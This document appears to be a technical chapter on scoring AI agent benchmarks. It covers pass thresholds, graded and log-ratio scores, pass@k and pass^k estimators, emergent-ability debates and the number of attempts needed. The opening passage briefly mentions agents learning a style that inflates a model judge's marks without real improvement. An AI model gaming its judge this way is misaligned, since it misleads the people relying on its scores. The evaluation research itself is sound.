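Thresholds on a model judge's marks lose information too. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) studies judges whose marks serve as rewards in training. Suppose two answers score 0.4 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. If training moves them to 0.1 and 0.9, one answer has become much worse, but the verdicts are the same. Cole simulated such changes for seven criteria on each of two question sets. None of the 14 changes showed up in pass-or-fail verdicts, but all did when the judge could also mark a criterion as partly met. Even a continuous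 scale can't distinguish real improvement from a learned style that raises all of an agent's marks in the same way.

Partial credit can also reduce the number of attempts needed for a comparison. But a score of 0.7 may describe a nearly finished job or a useless one, as in the example of the sales report with wrong figures.

### ALE-Bench with and without a threshold

The best agents on a benchmark may become hard to tell apart because the tasks have become too easy, which is the usual conclusion, or because the pass threshold hides differences that the tasks still reveal. Dong, Zhan and Hu tested the second explanation by rescoring existing runs in several ways.

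To compare the scoring rules, they sorted the top ten models into groups whose members the benchmark can't tell apart. They went down the ranking from the best model and began a new group whenever a model was significantly worse than the current group's top model. They set the test so that the chance of any false split was 5%.

ALE-Bench covers 40 programming contests, and its official score is average contest performance. By that score, the top ten models form three groups. Dong, Zhan and Hu then gave each run 1 if it reached the median human contestant's result and 0 if it didn't, and the three groups merged into one. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, which left almost nothing to separate them. Across all 145 models, 47.8% of runs beat the median human, and each of those runs scored 1 whether it won narrowly or by a lot.

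Giving partial credit to runs below the human result left the top ten in one group. Giving those runs 0 and awarding extra credit only for the margin above the human result restored all three groups, so the missing information was in how far runs exceeded the threshold. The split into three is somewhat fragile, because 40 tasks support only two groups with confidence. When Dong, Zhan and Hu randomly resampled the tasks, pass-or-fail scoring produced one group every time, while a graded score produced at least two in 99.6% of resamples.

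### Why a higher threshold moves the problem

A threshold distinguishes agents well only when their typical scores are near it, so raising it can separate the best agents but make the worst hard to tell apart. For example, suppose four agents' scores across tasks follow bell curves with averages of 0, 2, 4 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, they pass 16%, 84%, 99.9% and 100% of tasks, so the two best agents look almost equal. With a threshold of 5, they pass 0%, 0.1%, 16% and 84%, so the two worst look almost equal.

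The ALE-Bench data follow this pattern. Dong, Zhan and Hu compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 later ones.

| Scoring rule | Groups in the earlier top ten | Groups in the later top ten | Earlier models that score 0 on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Threshold at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Threshold chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
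| Six thresholds per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Using the contest winner's result as the pass threshold separates the later models, but 89% of the earlier models then score zero. Setting a separate threshold for each task, at the level half of the earlier models reached, also left the top ten later models tied. Using six thresholds per task worked much better because it amounts to a coarse graded score.

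In this comparison, Dong, Zhan and Hu simulated only a higher threshold on the same tasks, but a new version of a benchmark usually adds harder tasks as well. They also had to estimate the release dates of 63 later models, but the 32 with verifiable dates gave the same number of groups.

### The clipped log-ratio score

The last row of the table uses the logarithmic scale for measured quantities, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 3. Let x be the improvement over the baseline, so that x = 5 means five times as fast, and let f(x) be the credit for it. The formula follows from the requirement that successive improvements add up:

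f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

Setting y = x gives f(x²) = 2f(x). Repeating the step gives f(xᵃ) = a × f(x) for any whole number a. The rule also holds for fractions, since two improvements of √x make one improvement of x, so each gets half the credit. If f is continuous, the rule holds for every real number a.

Now let X be the improvement that the reference achieved, and give it a credit of 1. Any improvement x is some power of X, namely x = Xᵃ with a = log x / log X. Its credit is therefore

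f(x) = a × f(X) = log x / log X

Dong, Zhan and Hu add the two limits and a validity check, G, which is 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log x / log X))

In the earlier example, an expert cut a sales report's running time from 60 seconds to 12, so X = 5. An agent that cuts it to 4 seconds has x = 15 and scores log 15 / log 5 = 1.68. In the table, G is 1 on the assumption that the report's figures are correct.

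| Running time | Improvement | Pass at 12 seconds | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 seconds | 2.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 12 seconds | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 seconds | 15 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 0.3 seconds | 200 | 1 | 3 (3.29 before the limit) |

The limit of 3 is a convention that keeps any one of 40 tasks from adding more than 3/40 = 0.075 to the average. On ALE-Bench, it affected only 4% of runs. Agreement with human contest ratings was similar with limits of 2 or more and with no limit.

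An average of these scores is harder to interpret than a pass rate. An agent that matches the expert on every task averages 1, and so does an agent that reaches the limit on a third of the tasks and fails the rest. A company that needs dependable work would strongly prefer the first agent. Dong, Zhan and Hu therefore recommend reporting the share of valid results first, then the average score.

### Where credit above the reference did not help

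The same rescoring had mixed results on other benchmarks. The table shows how many groups the top ten models fall into (for SWE-fficiency, all seven models).

| Benchmark | Runs better than the reference | Official score | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above the reference too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
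| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

SWE-fficiency, like AlgoTune, requires agents to make programs faster. Scoring each task as pass or fail against the expert's speedup separated the models into four groups, and extra credit for beating the expert added no more. Partial credit for smaller speedups was more useful. The official score is continuous but did worst, because it is a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest results the most weight. For example, the harmonic mean of speedups of 4, 4 and 1 is 2, while their ordinary average is 3. Failed tasks therefore dominate the total and blur the differences between models. How an evaluator averages the scores can matter as much as whether each task allows partial credit.

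On MLE-bench, medals separated the top ten agents into four groups, while the graded score separated them into only three. Kaggle competitions use many different measures, and a few extreme values added more noise than information. Dong, Zhan and Hu used a linear scale for MLE-bench because many of these measures have no natural zero. Giving credit for results above the reference seems to help mainly when the best agents already pass nearly everything. When they don't, a threshold can be better.

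### How rankings change with the threshold

Conclusions drawn at a fixed threshold such as 0.75 might have been different at 0.70 or 0.80. Ye and colleagues checked this by recalculating their results at six other thresholds. At each one, they ranked the 14 models by the share of tasks that each passed on all three attempts, and compared the ranking with the one at 0.75. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order.

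| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Fourteen models make 91 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.93 means that about three pairs changed order, and 0.74 means that about twelve did. The ranking is therefore fairly stable for thresholds near 0.75, but a threshold of 0.90 would have led to quite different ranks for some models.

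The weights in the score have a similar effect. When completion and robustness were weighted equally, the ranking by average score barely changed (0.93), but the ranking by tasks passed on all three attempts changed more (0.78), because the new weights move borderline attempts across the pass threshold. With equal weights, a safe attempt in a run without tool failures would need a completion of only 0.5 to pass.

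A small change in the pass threshold, the score needed to pass a task, can change whether a model meets a success criterion even if every model keeps its rank. Suppose the criterion requires an agent to pass at least 60% of tasks on all three attempts. GPT-5.4 passed 97 of the 161 general office and workflow tasks (60.2%) on all three attempts. If a slightly higher threshold turned one of those 97 into a failure, the share would fall to 59.6% and GPT-5.4 would no longer meet the criterion. Evaluators who use such a criterion should set the pass threshold before seeing the scores and also report the result at nearby thresholds.

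### Can a threshold make progress look sudden?

Thresholds also affect how progress looks over time. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and large ones have. On some tasks, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose steeply. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei says that these abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to anticipate dangerous abilities.

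Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the attempt passes only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the success rate is pᴸ. For ten steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success rate on the whole task |
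|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the success rate stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of passing none of 100 tasks, so it appears to lack the ability completely.

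Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of models with multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy on four- or five-digit answers jumped with model size when only a fully correct answer counted, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong symbols in the same answers. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two score functions that give 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else.

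They also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead set a pass threshold and counted only the images whose error was below it, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

They concluded only that some claimed jumps come from the choice of score function, not that language models can't have emergent abilities. They also acknowledged that errors aren't independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, later measured this on a simple task, keeping a running total of numbers from a list. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps it had made a mistake in over half of its attempts. Models were more likely to err when their earlier mistakes were in their context, although models that reason before answering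 largely avoided this.

One objection is that users often need the whole answer. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a jump from 3% to 90% correct is a real change for them, even if accuracy per step rose smoothly. A steady score can also understate progress. An increase in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks small, but by the same formula it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Sinha and colleagues use this argument to caution against reading small gains on short tasks as a slowdown.

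Another objection is that some jumps remain when the score is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, tested them on 12 sets of questions, and compared the results with each model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On four of the sets, including the exam questions in MMLU, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For MMLU and the other set of exam questions, they also tried continuous scores based on the probability that the model gave each answer, and improvement still began at about the same loss. Performance climbed gradually afterwards, so the change is closer to a bend than a jump. One of the continuous scores had also been changing before the bend, though Du and colleagues argue that this needn't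 mean the models were getting better at the task.

A continuous score may not make progress predictable either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined each step in calculating multiple-choice scores. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, only 40% of questions had such a strong correlation, because the result then also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while a wrong answer's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model gives the correct answer more probability but now chooses the wrong one. A continuous score that includes the wrong options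 has the same problem.

More recent work points to chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. On a task of adding long numbers, the models formed two clusters, one mostly successful and one mostly failing. The likelihood of being in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they see a jump when one model lands in the failing cluster and the next size up lands in the successful one. The clusters remained under a continuous score, so a threshold can't fully explain the jumps.

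*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sudden jumps in ability within single training runs. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which takes only one correct prediction, so errors can't compound over steps. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model. At the same point, the model learned which earlier numbers to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. The models were small and the tasks very simple, so the result is little evidence of how often agents improve this way on long tasks.

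The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score function explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which jumps reflect changes inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends investigating a particular case by using a continuous score where possible and looking at easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent goes from passing none of 100 ten-step tasks to passing 35, its developer can check the accuracy per step in earlier versions. If that accuracy rose gradually from 50% to 90%, the improvement was visible before the agent passed any tasks. If it also jumped, a lower pass threshold would not have given an earlier warning.

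## Rules for combining repeated attempts

An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task in 35% of attempts (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Likewise, an agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 35% chance of passing it ten times in a row. A task usually requires every step to succeed, but an evaluator can choose how many attempts have to pass.

### Four rules for one task

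Suppose an agent has a success rate of p on one task, and its attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability of two passes is then p × p, and each further attempt multiplies it by p again. The probability that all k attempts pass is

pass^k = pᵏ

The agent misses the rule "at least one pass" only if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

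pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the rule "at least m of n", take one particular order of results with j passes and n − j failures. Its probability is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The number of such orders is (n choose j), the number of ways to pick which j of the n attempts pass. Adding up every acceptable number of passes gives

P(at least m of n) = the sum, for j from m to n, of (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

With p = 0.8, the probability of at least three passes in five is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94.

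If each attempt scores 0 or 1, requiring the average to reach a bar is the same as requiring a minimum number of passes. An average of at least 0.8 over five attempts, for example, means at least four passes. With graded scores, p is not enough to predict the result, because a very good attempt can make up for a poor one. The result depends on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the agent's scores. For a bar b and a fairly large n, the probability of reaching the bar is about Φ(√n × (μ − b)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the bar is 0.75 and σ is 0.3, an agent with a mean score of 0.8 reaches it about 70% of the time with 10 attempts and 95% of the time with 100.

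The table gives the probability of meeting each rule in five pass-or-fail attempts.

| Success rate | At least one pass | At least three | At least four (average of 0.8) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 77% |

If five attempts are independent, an agent with a 20% success rate has a 67% chance of passing at least once, while an agent with an 80% success rate has only a 33% chance of passing all five times. A verdict of "passed" therefore means little without the rule for combining attempts.

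A combined score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, k. As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any agent that ever passes, and pass^k approaches 0 for any agent that ever fails. An agent needs a success rate of only about 21% to have a 90% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, but about 99% to have the same chance of passing all ten. If the rule instead requires a fixed share of passes, such as 60%, more attempts distinguish agents with success rates above 60% from those below it more reliably.

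### Which rule suits which use

Milletarì and Kundu match the common measures to three practical questions. The average pass rate, or pass@1, shows how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Pass@k shows whether the agent can complete a task if allowed to retry, and pass^k shows whether it can repeat its success.

The same agent can score very differently under different rules. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of OSWorld's desktop tasks. It passed at least once on about 78% of the tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36% (pass^10). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports gaps between pass@k and pass^k of up to 24.9 percentage points.

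The choice of measure can also affect whether an agent appears to have improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra reinforcement learning, on the business tasks of Thinkingbox-Bench. Its average pass rate rose in all five business settings, including from 47.9% to 62.4% in bank support. At pass@5, however, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished, while the estimates of pass^k went up. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do. A developer who looked only at pass@20 would have missed this improvement, which customers would have noticed because they get one attempt each.

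### The origins of pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues tested models that turned pseudocode into programs. They generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its unit tests, small automatic checks on the code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used the measure to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They objected that an estimate from only k programs per problem varies too much from one run to the next, so they generated 200 programs per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

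Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, depends on k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which helps when only one has to work. Tuning an agent for pass@100 may therefore make its typical attempt worse.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark of simulated customer service. It argues that pass@k suits programming, where good tests exist and the aim is to discover a solution, while customer service needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Across attempts at a task, the customer's records and wishes stay the same but the wording of the conversation changes, so pass^k measures how well the agent handles different versions of one conversation.

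The best agent they tested, which used GPT-4o, passed about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. (A single task with a success rate of 61% would have a pass^8 of only 2%. The benchmark figure is higher because success rates differ between tasks.)

### Estimating by counting sets of attempts

An evaluator doesn't know p and has only n attempts, of which c passed. Chen et al. and Yao et al. estimate their measures by counting the possible sets of k attempts from those n.

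Suppose attempts A, B and C passed and D failed. The four attempts make six pairs: AB, AC, BC, AD, BD and CD. Both attempts passed in the first three pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. Every pair contains at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1.

In general there are (n choose k) sets of k attempts. Every attempt passed in (c choose k) of them, and every attempt failed in (n − c choose k). The estimates are therefore

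pass^k ≈ (c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and then averages over tasks.

These estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that if evaluators repeated the entire test many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Any given set of k attempts has a probability of pᵏ of passing throughout. The estimate is the average, over all such sets, of a score that is 1 if every attempt in the set passed and 0 otherwise. Each score has an expected value of pᵏ, so their average does too. The sets share attempts and so aren't independent, but the expected value of an average doesn't depend on independence.

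Raising the share of passes, c/n, to the power k can overestimate pass^k, although Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an explanation for developers, presents (c/n)ᵏ as the formula. In the example with four attempts, it gives (3/4)² = 0.56 instead of 0.5. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, this formula amounts to drawing attempts with replacement. It therefore includes the pairs AA, BB and CC, in which a single passed attempt is drawn twice and counted as two passes.

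The shortcut is biased upward for pass^k and downward for pass@k. Suppose one of ten attempts passed. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 126 exclude the pass, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 50%. The shortcut, which applies the observed 10% pass rate to each of the five attempts, gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

### Eight passes in ten attempts

The two methods differ most when k is close to n. Suppose an agent passes eight of ten attempts, and a company wants to know the agent's chance of passing eight times in a row. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

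| k | pass^k by counting | pass^k by the shortcut | pass@k by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 51.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 32.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% | 100% |

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and concludes that such an agent would serve eight users in a row well only 2.2% of the time. That reads too much into the number. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 16.8%. With ten attempts and k = 8, the counting method can give only four values, including 2.2%, and the result of any single test can be far from the true chance.

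The next table shows what would happen if evaluators repeated the ten-attempt test many times on an agent whose success rate is exactly 80%.

| Passes in ten | How often this happens | pass^8 by counting | pass^8 by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

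The counting method is right on average, but mainly because an occasional perfect series offsets many estimates that are too low. Its estimate is 2.2% or less in 62% of tests. The shortcut is exactly right when eight attempts pass, but its estimates average 12 points too high. Getting nine passes instead of eight raises the estimate by 26 points, while getting seven lowers it by only 11, so chance errors don't cancel out. Both methods have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which makes either estimate nearly useless here.

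The remedy is to run many more attempts than k. With 80 passes in 100 attempts, counting gives 15.6% and the shortcut gives 16.8%. The standard deviation of the counting estimate also falls to about 7 percentage points. If that many attempts cost too much, an evaluator can report pass^2 or pass^3, for which ten attempts give a much better estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues' own results show how sensitive the measure remains with 16 attempts. They tested a customer support agent on checking whether a payment qualifies for a refund, with simulated customers of different personalities. Its pass rate ranged from 88% to 94%, and its pass^8 from 23% to 50%. The lower figures correspond to 14 passes in 16 attempts and the higher ones to 15, so one extra pass more than doubled the pass^8 estimate.

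### At least m of n

"At least one" and "all" are the extremes of a scale, and many uses call for something in between. An office that reviews an agent's work every week might accept one failure in ten but not five. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, extend the counting method to such rules. From n attempts with c passes, the estimated probability of at least m passes in k is

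the sum, for j from m to k, of (c choose j) × (n − c choose k − j) / (n choose k)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose j passes, and the second is the number of ways to choose the remaining attempts from the failures. For the agent that passed eight of ten attempts, the estimated probability of at least three passes in four attempts is (112 + 70)/210 ≈ 87%. The formula reduces to pass@k when m = 1 and to pass^k when m = k.

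Liu and colleagues applied this rule to language models that answered hard mathematics questions, with 48 answers per question and k = 16. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they show how the rule can reverse a ranking.

| Model | At least 8 of 16 correct | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Large | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
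| DeepSeek R1 | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |

GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Mistral Large when half of the attempts at a question had to be right, but much lower when all of them did. Mistral Large could answer somewhat fewer questions, but it answered those more consistently. Liu and colleagues also average the results over all requirements stricter than half. This average is steadier than a score at a single cut-off, but it doesn't correspond to any one thing a user might need.

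### Unit tests are not attempts

The formulas assume that n counts separate attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake in which n is the number of unit tests on a single submission and c is the number that passed. They say this is current practice, but the faulty code they examine is from their own evaluation framework, CodeBench.

They illustrate the mistake with two invented agents that each submit one program. The first program passes four of ten tests, and the second passes two of five. Applied to the tests, the formula for pass@5 gives

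1 − (6 choose 5)/(10 choose 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976

for the first agent. The second program failed only three tests, so no set of five can consist entirely of failures, and the agent scores a perfect 1.000. Yet both programs passed 40% of their tests, and both failed the task, which requires a program to pass them all. The correct count for each agent is one attempt and no passes. One attempt isn't enough to estimate pass@5 at all.

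Applying pass@k to the tests of a single program is a mistake for two reasons. The tests aren't independent, because a single bug can make many of them fail. More importantly, pass@k counts one pass among k as success, which makes sense if each pass is a complete solution, but a program can pass one of five tests without solving the task.

To see how much the mistake could matter, Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents with eight attempts at each of ten tasks. Treating tests as attempts gave pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct scores were between 0.00 and 0.13. The simulation's setup affects the size of this gap but not its direction. In a small trial with a real agent on five SWE-bench Verified problems, the agent's programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one problem.

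Jiang and colleagues call the corrected measure "reliability@k". The name is misleading because the formula is still that of pass@k. An agent that passes one of eight attempts at a task scores 0.63 for k = 5, even though a customer would hardly call it reliable.

### When nobody can tell which attempt passed

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt passed. Chen and colleagues compare the measure to having the best of k programs picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. A user who gets ten programs and no tests needs another way to choose between them.

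"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" measured how much it helps to have an oracle, meaning tests that pick out a correct program. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions, generated 100 programs for each HumanEval problem. It solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose the program, and 44.5% when the program with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen, compared with 37.7% for a single program. Choosing by log-probability therefore found a working program in only 57% of the problems that had one. For a user without tests, 44.5% is the relevant figure, because reaching 77.5% requires tests to choose the program.

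The objection is much weaker when a task comes with a good check. A programmer can run the tests, and a mathematician can submit each attempted proof to a proof checker. Trying again until something works is then a normal way to use an agent, and pass@k describes it well, as long as the report also gives the cost of k attempts. Even an agent that succeeds on only 10% of attempts has a 95% chance of passing at least once in 29 attempts.

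But the user's check has to be as good as the benchmark's grader. Benchmarks usually mark programs with hidden tests, and a programmer's own tests may be weaker. Retries also give a faulty check more chances to accept bad work, as with a faulty grader. Failed attempts must be harmless too. A programmer can delete a broken program, but a company can't easily take back a refund its agent sent to the wrong customer.

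Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested retries on OSWorld when an agent learns only that it has failed. With up to five retries, the success rate of the GPT-5 agent rose from 57.6% to 64.5%, and that of an agent using Kimi 2.5 rose from 50.8% to 62.3%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, the rates reached 73.0% and 72.7%. Both kinds of feedback relied on the benchmark's grading, so an office worker without a reliable check should expect smaller gains.

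### Consistency apart from accuracy

An agent can have a low pass^k because it can't do most of the tasks or because it does them inconsistently. If it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, a company can assign it the first half and leave the rest to staff. The company can't divide the work this way when the agent passes each task only half of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates the two cases. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

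outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Consistency is calculated for each task from the observed share of passes, then averaged over tasks. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the agent passes all or none of them, 0.36 if it passes four or one, and 0.04 if it passes three or two. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the agent's accuracy, which is its average pass rate.

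Outcome consistency is one of their twelve measures, which fall into four groups:

- *Consistency* covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- *Robustness* is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, or when someone rewords the request.
- *Predictability* covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, with two separate measures for whether 80% confidence means 80% success and whether confidence is higher on passes than on failures. A third measure combines them.
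- *Safety* covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Safety is reported separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks in tau-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the latest results. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Five of the agents show how accuracy and consistency can come apart:

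| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent is almost as consistent as the most accurate one because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. The two agents near 50% accuracy differ much more in consistency, although an ordinary leaderboard would show them as nearly equal. The less consistent of the two has the higher overall score because it does better on robustness and predictability. A company that needs the same outcome every time should therefore look at the separate measures.

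Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability across models released over 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

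The outcome measure depends on accuracy more than it appears to. An agent with an accuracy of 80% can't score below (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, however inconsistent it is, while an agent with an accuracy of 50% can score 0. Using only five attempts per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. On a task with a true success rate of 50%, the formula should give 0, but with five attempts it gives 0.2 on average, because the observed share of passes is never exactly half. Princeton defends the formula as a description of the attempts that took place. The formula replaced an earlier version that mistakenly gave 0 to every task whose attempts didn't all pass or all fail. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and another harness might produce a different profile.

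Some of the inconsistency between attempts comes from the tasks themselves. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that removing randomness from the model's choices raised pass^3 for two smaller agents but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Rewriting the instructions improved consistency more reliably. OSWorld's requests sometimes have several reasonable readings, but the grader accepts only one, so an agent that picks a different reading each time passes some attempts and fails others. When the instructions stated the grader's requirements explicitly, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

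## How many tasks and attempts are enough

An agent that passes a task only some of the time can meet or miss a success criterion by chance. Evaluators can calculate how often this will happen and run enough tests to make it rare, though they can't rule it out.

### The error rates of a criterion

Suppose a company wants an agent that passes at least half of its attempts at a task, and accepts any agent that passes at least 5 of 10. It would wrongly accept an agent with a true success rate of 40% about 37% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a rate of 60% about 17% of the time. Both figures come from the binomial formula for "at least m of n". With more attempts, both errors become much less common.

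| Rule | Agent with a 40% rate meets it | Agent with a 60% rate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 10 | 37% | 17% |
| At least 10 of 20 | 24% | 13% |
| At least 25 of 50 | 10% | 6% |
| At least 50 of 100 | 3% | 2% |

A wrong yes is more likely than a wrong no here because an agent that passes exactly half of its attempts meets the rule. The company could require 7 passes in 10 instead. The 40% agent would meet that rule only 5% of the time, but the 60% agent would fail to meet it 62% of the time. Changing the number of passes required makes one error less likely and the other more likely, while running more attempts reduces both.

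The number of attempts needed depends on how close an agent's success rate might be to the requirement. To keep both errors near 5%, an evaluator needs about 70 attempts if agents are 10 percentage points above or below the requirement, 270 if they are 5 points away and 1,700 if they are 2 points away. Few companies care whether an agent passes 49% or 51% of the time, so it makes sense to decide first which differences matter. These figures assume that the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance and doesn't stop early when the results look good.

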